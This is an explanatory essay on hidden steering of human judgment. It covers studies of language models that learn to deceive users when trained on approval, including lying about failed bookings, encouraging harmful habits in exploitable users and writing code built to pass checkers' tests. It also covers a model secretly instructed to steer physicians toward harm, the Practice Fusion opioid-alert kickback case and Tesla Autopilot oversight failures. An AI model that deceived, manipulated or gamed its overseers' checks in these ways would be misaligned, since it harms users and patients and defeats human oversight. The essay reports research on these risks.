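Engineers gave all these systems a model of the person's trust or beliefs. A language model can learn to mislead people without being given one, if its training rewards their approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

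In another task, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits. The researchers made only 2% of them likely to reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed this behaviour.

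Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model being trained from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

Other language models played the users in these experiments, and the researchers designed some of them to be easy to exploit. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on real people. They trained models on rewards that imitated human judgments, then paid 35 people to check answers about long texts, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students to check computer programs, with ten minutes for each program.

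Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. Checkers caught 70% of wrong programs before the training and 52% after it. For wrong answers about texts, the share they caught fell from 59% to 35% with one training reward and from 53% to 30% with another. The checkers didn't put in less effort, and they spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs than on the earlier ones.

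The programming results also show how training can defeat an independent check. The students could write and run their own tests. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student ran, but afterwards they could pass all of the student's tests. The researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because an earlier trial had shown that people check programs with simple tests. The training therefore took the students' checks into account, much as the vendor designed its leak test around the operator's phone call. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less often.

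In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs received more approval than average. This suggests that some real users reward the kind of behaviour that Williams and colleagues had to simulate, though the study doesn't establish that training on approval caused it.

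## Prescribing alerts paid for by an opioid maker

Training on approval can produce steering that nobody asked for, but Practice Fusion, a San Francisco software company, steered doctors on behalf of a paying customer. It gave doctors its electronic health record software free, and drug companies paid it to add alerts that appeared during patient visits. An opioid maker paid nearly $1 million for an alert about pain, which ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019.

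The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true when it settled criminal charges. It calls the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X", which prosecutors later identified in the department's *Information* against Purdue Pharma as Purdue, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue wanted to sell more extended-release opioids, which act over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose and death than immediate-release ones.

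### What the doctor saw

The alert had three parts. The first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten. The second suggested a questionnaire called the Brief Pain Inventory if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third told the doctor to make a follow-up plan. It appeared after two scores of four or more within four months, or once a patient with chronic pain had completed the questionnaire.

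The doctor filled in the plan by choosing from a drop-down menu. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which set out the charges against Practice Fusion, reproduces the menu. It listed ten options alphabetically, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a pain specialist. The seventh was opioid therapy, either short-acting or extended-release. The menu did not indicate which treatment suited which patient.

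Suppose a man sprains his ankle in September and rates the pain at five, then strains his back in November and rates that pain at four. Neither problem is chronic, but the two scores trigger the third alert, and its menu lists extended-release opioids and physical therapy as equal options. Guidelines that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published in March 2016 reserved extended-release opioids for patients with severe, continuous pain who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. For chronic pain, the guidelines recommended other treatments over opioids.

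Staff at both companies read the guidelines while designing the alert but did not build in the recommendations. They took most of the menu from an article on opioid abuse in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and added opioids to the menu. The article warned that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain. It also listed extended-release drugs among the risk factors for overdose or addiction and recommended screening patients for substance-use disorders, but the companies left out the risk factors and the screening.

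### Who designed it

Practice Fusion began discussing alerts with Purdue in 2013. One early proposal was to screen patients for their suitability for long-term opioid treatment, including any history of substance abuse. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charges against Purdue, the company did not pursue this proposal and wanted an alert that would increase sales.

By 2015, Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses as public concern about opioids grew. Practice Fusion proposed to target patients who had never taken opioids or were taking immediate-release ones. It calculated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. An employee told colleagues to keep the expected return on investment out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. In the contract, which took effect in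 March 2016, the companies promised to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of any Purdue product.

Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert. Purdue's director of electronic marketing and the Practice Fusion salesman on the account, neither of them a doctor, then proposed changes to make the alert more likely to increase prescriptions. One change added extended-release opioids to the treatment options. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved it.

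The U.S. Department of Justice also charged that Purdue's marketers helped choose the questionnaire, define chronic pain and set the logic that triggered the alerts. A Purdue physician listed concerns in April 2016, including that the company "can't look as if we are directing information or therapy", and raised concerns again in June. According to the charges, this led to a new plan for analysing the data that no longer focused on switches to extended-release drugs. The alerts went live unchanged in July.

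### What Practice Fusion admitted

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. About $26.4 million of this covered a criminal fine and the forfeited payment from Purdue. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, as the department announced in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Some of those claims concerned false statements about the software's features, so the total does not measure the harm the pain alert caused.

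Practice Fusion admitted that the payment was an illegal kickback, that it had designed the alert to increase Purdue's sales, and that the alert departed from accepted guidelines. It also admitted that the alert had appeared about 230 million times, and that providers who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The charges also list 230 million as the number of patient visits. This is probably a mistake, because the company had counted 21 million visits with alerts by the end of November 2016, and at that pace the total would have reached roughly 140 million by the spring of 2019.

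Prosecutors charged that the alert led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions, but Practice Fusion did not admit that it caused the higher rate of prescribing. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), which suspended the charges for three years, the company would have to admit this only if it broke the agreement and failed to correct the breach.

The civil settlement also covered thirteen other arrangements in which drug companies had sponsored alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged, but did not prove, that sponsors had chosen the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for who received them and sometimes drafted the wording.

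Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to federal charges that included conspiring to pay Practice Fusion kickbacks.

### The effect on prescribing

The best available estimate comes from *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025). The study compared 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert existed with physicians in the same areas and specialties who used other software. The table shows how many long-acting opioid prescriptions the average physician in each group wrote per year for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

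| Years | Practice Fusion users | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the alert | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 2016–2018, alert introduced | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 2019–2021, alert removed | 9.5 | 8.7 |

Both groups cut back, but Practice Fusion's users did so more slowly. After adjusting for differences between physicians, areas and patients, Li and Zhou estimate that these users wrote 5.9% more long-acting prescriptions in 2016–2018 than they otherwise would have. That is about 0.8 extra prescriptions per physician per year, or roughly 4,300 a year across the group. Prosecutors counted users and patients outside this sample, so their figure of tens of thousands is plausible. Prescriptions for short-acting opioids, which the alert wasn't meant to promote, didn't change significantly.

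The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the alert. The result still holds if they would have drifted apart by up to three-quarters of their largest single-year divergence before 2016. The evidence is weaker if they would have drifted apart by the full amount. Li and Zhou also inferred exposure from the software each physician had adopted, and did not know which physicians saw the alert.

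The gap grew to 11.6% in 2019–2021, after Practice Fusion had removed the alert. Li and Zhou attribute this to habit. They found a similar gap among physicians who had moved to a new city or workplace and would have had mostly new patients, which makes it less likely that addicted patients were sustaining the prescriptions. Practice Fusion's users could still have been slower to change for some other reason. But the gap was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement attracted more attention, as one would expect if learning about the scheme led doctors to reconsider their habits.

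### Why the doctor's veto did not expose the scheme

Doctors could ignore every alert. If the prosecutors' figure is right, the alert appeared between 2,300 and 23,000 times for each additional prescription. The scheme cost Purdue nearly $1 million, so it could be profitable even if doctors refused almost every alert, because it needed only a small increase in prescribing spread over many doctors.

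The shift was also too small for any one doctor to notice. A doctor who looked through her own records would probably have found that she was prescribing fewer long-acting opioids than before. The effect appeared only in comparison with doctors who used other software, and she had no access to their records.

The prescriber could check each prescription independently by examining the patient, reading the drug's label and consulting the CDC guidelines. But she would not have learned from any of these that a drug company's marketers had helped design the alert. She also had little reason to object to the prompts, since recording pain and planning treatment are normal parts of care. US regulators treat some decision support more leniently if a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations, but the official basis for this alert was a recognised measure of care quality.

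The alert was manipulative because it served a hidden commercial aim and presented sponsor-influenced options as neutral clinical guidance. Practice Fusion's users did not know that Purdue had paid for the alert, so they had no reason to treat its suggestions as advertising. The pipeline operator in the earlier example, by contrast, knew about the vendor's fee and could allow for it.

The companies had much better evidence than the doctors did. In December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alert began. Its data also showed that pain had fallen in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the lowest share for any treatment it analysed. Those patients may have had pain that was harder to treat, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the drugs worked. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered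 pausing the programme, but the alert kept running. Practice Fusion did not explain the commercial aim in the materials it supplied for Purdue's legal review.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charges, the companies also presented a poster on the alert at a public symposium. The poster reported that the share of treatment plans listing opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%, but it included no analysis of the opioids doctors had prescribed. Viewers could have concluded that the alert was reducing opioid use.

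Christina Nolan, the US attorney for Vermont, said her office had discovered the scheme but did not explain how (Medical Xpress, 2020). Practice Fusion told federal investigators several times that it had found nothing troubling. It did not disclose what it had done even after they requested documents about Purdue.

### Independent review of sponsored alerts

Practice Fusion removed all its sponsored alerts after prosecutors told the company they were ready to bring charges. The settlement then required it to hire an outside oversight organisation, which had to approve any new sponsored alert before doctors could see it. The reviewers could ask who was paying for an alert and whether it followed medical guidelines, which a doctor could not practically investigate during a visit. A single review before release could also protect every doctor who later received the alert.

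The company also had to publish the evidence. In April 2020, prosecutors announced a website with more than 400 documents (U.S. Department of Justice, *Public Repository of Documents Relating to Practice Fusion, Inc.’s Resolution of Conspiracy*, 2020). The site let doctors and researchers examine how the companies had planned the alert, which was no longer in use by then.

The first oversight organisation resigned, and prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had failed to replace it, had not given it adequate access to information and witnesses, and had left some of its expenses unpaid. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement. The dispute ended in March 2022 with a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension of the agreement, but no finding of liability, according to the department's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

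If the allegations were true, the company controlled the evidence the reviewers needed to check it, which was similar to the problem the doctors had. The requirement also applied only to Practice Fusion, and only while the agreement lasted. Other vendors could still sell sponsored alerts without this kind of review, subject to ordinary kickback law.

### Tracing the same bias in a learned system

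The pain alert followed fixed rules, so two patients with the same diagnosis and pain scores would set off the same prompts. Investigators could read its triggers and menu, compare them with the guidelines and identify the changes that marketers had asked for.

A system that learns from data could favour a sponsor's drug without any rule that mentions the drug. The preference could come from the choice of training examples, or from rewarding the system for prescriptions that followed its advice. It might also appear only with certain doctors or patients, just as the therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits only in the users who would reward it. Li and Zhou note that decision support is already difficult for clinicians and regulators to assess because it is increasingly complex and opaque.

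Much of the case against Practice Fusion rested on emails and contracts, and a sponsor that ordered a bias in a learned system would probably leave similar records. But if a developer trained the system on a commercial measure and nobody asked for a bias, there might be no such records. Investigators would have to look for the bias in the system's behaviour, for instance by giving it pairs of patient records that differ in only one detail, or by comparing versions trained with and without the sponsor's data. The second test would require the vendor's cooperation. Conversational systems would be even harder to test, because they can word the same recommendation differently for each doctor.

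## An AI instructed to mislead 225 physicians

Unlike Practice Fusion's alert, which showed every doctor the same menu, a chatbot can explain its recommendation, answer a doctor's objections and try again. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed a model to steer physicians towards harm. Physicians who used this model made the harmful choice about half the time, and only two suspected that it was steering them.

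That is a problem for hospitals that rely on the physician to catch errors as "the final filter", in the words of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

### How the experiment worked

The 225 physicians came from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. All of them worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of people with severe strokes, head injuries and other threats to the brain, and the test cases came from the same field. For each case, they made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment, with an AI assistant to help them.

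Every physician used the same model under two instructions. One was to steer the physician towards the correct option at certain decision points, and the other was to steer her towards a harmful one. Experts decided by consensus which options were correct and which were harmful. The physicians did not know about either instruction.

Both versions therefore steered the physicians without telling them. The version the researchers called aligned pushed towards an aim the physicians shared. The adversarial version is a clearer case of manipulation than the pain alert, because it pushed towards an aim they would have rejected. Each physician used both versions, so differences in skill between physicians can't explain the results.

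### What the physicians decided

The results cover 2,485 decision points at which the model had a target, about 11 per physician. The "neither" row is what remains after subtracting the other two rates.

| | Aligned AI | Adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

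After statistical adjustment, the adversarial instruction raised the rate of harmful decisions by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Physicians avoided the harmful option about half the time, but in about half of those cases they still did not choose the correct one.

Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 noticed something odd, but only two physicians reported suspecting that the AI was steering them. A physician with that suspicion has a reason to discard everything the AI has told her, while one who thinks it is a little unreliable may double-check one answer and trust the next.

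More experienced physicians had no clear advantage, but some physicians do seem to have resisted much better than others. If half the decision points fell in each condition, every physician faced five or six with the adversarial AI. If the risk had been 49% each time, only about six of the 225 would have avoided harm altogether, but 35 did. Some of the 35 may have had cases in which the harmful option was easier to reject. Others may have had a habit, such as settling on an answer before asking the AI, that hospitals could teach once it was identified.

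The study compared bad advice with very good advice. The researchers had given the aligned version the correct answers to aim for, which an ordinary assistant doesn't have. Physicians working alone would probably have been right less than 83% of the time, so part of the fall from 83% to 25% comes from losing an unusually good advisor. The rise in harmful decisions is harder to explain this way, because specialists working alone would have to choose the harmful option very often.

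### Advice that is merely wrong

Two earlier experiments tested physicians with an advisor that made mistakes but wasn't arguing for a particular answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one of them, the trial of 44 physicians with AI training mentioned earlier. The physicians, all in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases in the summer of 2025. Half of them could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the cases. About 70% in both groups chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

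Physicians given clean advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment. Their first diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with clean advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points. These averages include three cases in which both groups had clean advice. If the errors did not lower accuracy in those cases, the gap in correct first diagnoses was about 37 points in the three flawed cases, twice the average.

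Physicians did much better in a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) reports on 38 intensive care physicians who treated simulated patients at Imperial College London. Each room had a mannequin to examine, a monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves, and two of the six that each physician saw were dangerously high or low.

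The researchers then asked each physician whether she would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically (an objection veto). Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% when it includes requests for a senior colleague's opinion.

The study probably overestimates how often physicians would catch an AI's misleading advice. The errors were extreme, and the researchers had told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the tool on live patients. The physicians had also chosen their own doses first, which made a very different recommendation easy to spot. Physicians given identical information chose widely varying doses, so a smaller error could have passed as a reasonable difference of opinion.

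The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations in a hospital were unsafe, physicians who behaved this way would stop about 8 of those 10 and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Few hospitals would accept so many interruptions, and physicians who kept finding the advice was safe would probably become less strict.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked. After an unsafe recommendation, they spent more time looking at the AI's screen, but not significantly more looking at the patient, the monitor or the charts. They seem to have recognised the bad doses from what they already knew, without making an additional independent check. This works when the advice is obviously strange, but an adversarial advisor can choose a target that looks normal.

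### What a conversation adds

The physicians in Barrit and colleagues' experiment could question their assistant, but half of their targeted decisions were still harmful. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, which describes an experiment with diagnostic advice on X-rays, suggests that automated advice could lead doctors to look for evidence that confirms it because it is harder to question than a colleague's. A doctor who consults a colleague, it notes, usually reviews the case first and then talks it through.

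If a wrong diagnosis is simply displayed on a screen, a scan that doesn't fit it may be enough to make a physician reject it. But a conversational model can give her a reason to disregard the scan. Her questions also reveal which parts of the model's argument she doubts, so questioning the model to check it can help it persuade her.

The order of the decisions may also help a model with a target. If a physician accepts a wrong diagnosis early in a case, a treatment that would have looked dangerous may look like the standard response, and she can approve it without making another mistake in reasoning. Random errors are less likely to fit together like this, and may even contradict one another, which would warn her.

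These explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm them. Both versions of the AI could hold a conversation, so the results don't separate the effect of the dialogue from the effect of bad advice. To do that, researchers would have to give some physicians the same harmful recommendations as fixed text.

Fixed advice can do as much damage in some settings. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, radiologists saw only a suggested category for each image, with no argument for it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings among moderately experienced readers from 81.3% to 24.8%. That drop of about 57 points is close to the 58-point drop in correct decisions with the adversarial AI. The tasks were different, but the size of the adversarial AI's effect alone doesn't prove that conversation caused it.

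The role of experience may be better evidence. Experience partly protected the radiologists. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a similar result in primary care. Experienced physicians coped better with an AI's wrong explanations because they could compare them with what they already knew, though they deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. Barrit and colleagues found no clear protection from experience. Perhaps experts lose their usual advantage when a model can answer their objections. Or perhaps all 225 physicians knew the field well, and their expertise differed too little for an effect to show.

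Conversation does not always change a physician's mind, either. In the sepsis study, the researcher playing the nurse tried up to three times to talk each of the 38 physicians out of their decision about stopping an unsafe recommendation. Only two gave in, both junior. The nurse followed a script and spoke after the physicians had decided, whereas the adversarial AI took part while they were still deciding.

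### What a hospital would change

Barrit and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise and decision-making authority alone cannot make conversational AI safe. The word "alone" matters because physicians at work have other protections. They can examine patients, see how they respond to treatment and talk to the people around them. The experiment used simulated cases and measured the decisions physicians made with an AI, not those of a whole clinical team.

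A colleague who examined the patient without using the assistant would be a strong independent check. In the sepsis study, requests for a second opinion rose from 40% before physicians saw a recommendation to 57% after they saw an unsafe one, and junior physicians asked more often than senior ones. But those unsafe doses were extreme enough to worry people, whereas most physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial AI noticed nothing unusual and so would have had little reason to call a colleague.

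A hospital could get around this by requiring a second opinion before certain treatments, whether or not the first physician is worried. The second physician would need to see the original scans and charts. If she heard only her colleague's summary, she would get a version of the case that the AI had helped shape. If she consulted the same assistant, it could mislead her too.

Patients can also correct a physician, though many people in neurocritical care are unconscious or unable to speak. Even patients who can speak may have consulted an AI before the appointment. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw the doctor. The experiment lasted a month and covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a large public hospital in China.

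The chatbot attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of legal liability, since recommending the wrong drug exposes them to more risk than recommending an unnecessary test.

Doctors' decisions moved in the same direction. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, but across everyone offered it, the share who received a prescription fell 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87%. The share of visits that included a test rose 2.7 points from 23%. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' views, which is normally a good quality in a doctor.

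The steering did no apparent harm. The hospital may have been overprescribing, and patients with access were, if anything, slightly less likely to return within two weeks. But the doctors changed what they did because of an advisor they had never consulted. A doctor who questions her patient to check an AI's advice may get an answer influenced by that AI or another one.

Rejecting advice also has consequences in real practice that it doesn't have in a simulation. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives the example of a specialist who judges a patient's thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be blamed if the AI turns out to be right. She may also be more likely to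 lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported by Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

So the simulation could have made physicians look either worse or better than they would be at work. Being responsible for a real patient should make them more careful, and events at the bedside would expose some bad decisions before they did lasting damage. On the other hand, they would have other patients waiting and more to lose by disagreeing. The 49% is a poor forecast for any particular hospital. But real conditions would have to prevent about 24 of every 25 harmful decisions to bring it down to the 2% seen with the aligned AI.

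### Steering that nobody ordered

The experiment measured how physicians respond to a hostile assistant but did not estimate how often they will meet one. If an assistant pushed towards harm at one decision point in 1,000 and otherwise behaved like the aligned version, it would add about half a harmful decision per 1,000 to the 20 that physicians make anyway. If someone gave every copy the adversarial instruction, the number would rise from 20 to about 490 per 1,000.

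The second possibility deserves more attention because both versions were the same model. A hospital could thoroughly test and approve a model yet learn little about what it would do under a different instruction. Someone who controls a hosted assistant's instructions, for example the vendor, a dishonest employee or an intruder, might be able to change them without changing the model, and the product would look the same to physicians.

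An assistant can also become biased without being ordered to cause harm. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 AI models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The advertiser wants sales, as Purdue did, but does not need to corrupt the developer or write the model's instructions. A physician who saw only the answer might never learn of the advertisement.

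Such influences are weaker than the adversarial instruction and have a different aim. The experiment doesn't show how physicians would respond to them. They might cause less harm in each case because the recommended drug would often be acceptable, but that might also make them harder to notice, as the pain alert was.

The physicians in the experiment had no warning that their assistant might deliberately mislead them. A warning might have helped, but people find it difficult to stay suspicious of a tool that is nearly always right, and suspicion is a drawback when the advice is good.

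### The value of honest advice

That downside can be large. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software estimated the risk of cancer, sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

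Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference could have been due to chance. In interim results, radiologists with AI support also had 44% fewer readings to do.

The system was accurate enough to justify giving most mammograms less human attention, but this also gave the software some control over the check on its own work. If it wrongly gave a mammogram a low score, the image would go to one radiologist instead of two, and she would also see the low score. The trial shows that the arrangement works with software whose aim is to find cancer, but it did not test software with another aim.

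Pathologists have also done well with AI advice that is usually right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists were more accurate overall with an AI's help than without it. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted assessments, or 2.3%. In 32 assisted assessments, the pathologist became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer, and 12 of these met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer.

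These 12 cases are a tenth of the AI's errors, a far lower proportion than in the experiments with planted mistakes. The pathologists may have been better at resisting bad advice, or the AI may have made its mistakes on slides where they would have gone wrong anyway. Only better resistance would protect a patient from an AI that chose its errors deliberately.

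## Driver assistance and what the car tells the driver

A driver whose car steers itself can check its driving by looking through the windscreen, and no software chooses what she sees there. Few of the physicians in these experiments had such an independent check. But the driver's check works only while she is looking, and much of what the car and its maker tell her affects whether she looks.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into levels. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and takes over whenever the car makes a mistake. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Its Traffic-Aware Cruise Control keeps a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, and its Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also responds to traffic signals and drives on city streets, but it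 is still Level 2, so the driver has to supervise it just as closely.

At this level, the driver holds an objection veto over everything the car does. The car enters a junction without asking her and carries on unless she brakes or turns the wheel. The share of its errors she catches therefore depends on whether she is watching when they happen, which may be for only a few seconds in a journey of several hours.

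### What the car reports

A screen in the car shows the road as the software detects it. If a lorry on the road is missing from the screen, that is a clue that the software hasn't detected it, but the driver will notice only if she compares the screen with the road.

Other messages are about the driver. Tesla requires her to keep her hands on the wheel, and a cabin camera monitors her for signs of inattention. Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, a page from its European manual, describes an alert that tells the driver to take a break. The alert works only above 65 km/h, after at least ten minutes of driving, and when self-driving is off.

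The car can also alert the driver when its own abilities have deteriorated. For example, the screen may show "FSD Degraded" when poor visibility impairs the cameras. A driver who has seen such alerts before will probably assume that the cameras have a clear view when no alert appears, so a missing alert can mislead her as much as a false one.

### What happened in the Autopilot crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). They set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In another 145, the car lost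 grip on a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer.

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of these crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten. It was visible for less than two seconds in only 8.

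Most drivers did not use this time to react. In the 135 crashes where the car's records showed how the driver responded, 82% of drivers never braked or braked only in the last second, and 78% never steered or steered only in the last second. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla hit the side of a lorry that was turning across a rural highway. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

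These crashes are good evidence of how drivers fail to correct the car, but they don't show how often drivers fail. A driver who brakes in time leaves no crash report, so the investigators saw almost none of the successes. They also could not calculate a reliable crash rate for Autopilot, because Tesla's cars mostly report a crash automatically when an airbag or a similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

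In 2022, NHTSA had already found that many drivers in these crashes satisfied the car's attention checks by keeping their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but took no action. The car can easily detect a hand on the wheel, but this is weak evidence of where the driver is looking.

Fortune (2022) reported from the agency's documents that Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than a second before impact. At 110 km/h, a car covers 30.6 metres in a second and needs nearly 60 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on, so a driver at that speed who waited for the handover could not have stopped in time.

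### How the design discouraged supervision

NHTSA compared Autopilot with Level 2 systems from other manufacturers. If a driver turned the wheel slightly, for instance to give a cyclist more room, the other systems it tested let her steer and then resumed lane keeping automatically. Autopilot resisted her steering and then switched Autosteer off. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

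The same feature caused mode confusion. When a driver's steering cancelled Autosteer, the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering it. The drivers who crashed this way seem not to have known that they had turned Autosteer off. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a weak check on attention with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors tended to use words such as "assist" or "team". In NHTSA's view, the result was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

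Tesla recalled all 2.03 million US cars with Autopilot in December 2023. It accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and sent out a software update that made warnings more prominent and added checks for drivers using Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approaching traffic signals. Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, reported that drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose the use of Autosteer. About 98.8% of the cars had the update by the end of 2025, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

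NHTSA doubted that the update was enough. On the day it closed the investigation, it opened a review of the recall. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars, none with a recorded injury, and reports that the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A driver is most likely to turn off a safeguard when it annoys her most, which may be when she is paying least attention.

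NHTSA published no comparable count of crashes that the update prevented, so twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the recall failed. The electric-car news site Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, steering customers towards FSD at $99 a month. Cars that already had Autopilot remain on the road.

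### Late alerts in poor visibility

In Autopilot's frontal crashes, the driver could usually have seen the danger herself. Glare, fog and dust can make this harder because they may impair her view and the car's cameras at the same time. FSD relies on cameras alone, so Tesla gave it software to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and to warn the driver.

NHTSA has linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to failures of Tesla's FSD to warn drivers about poor visibility. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the system either did not detect the poor conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Investigators found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA in June 2024.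 According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Nine is a small number for a system in about 3.2 million vehicles, but NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden others. In March 2026, the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, which usually precedes a recall decision.

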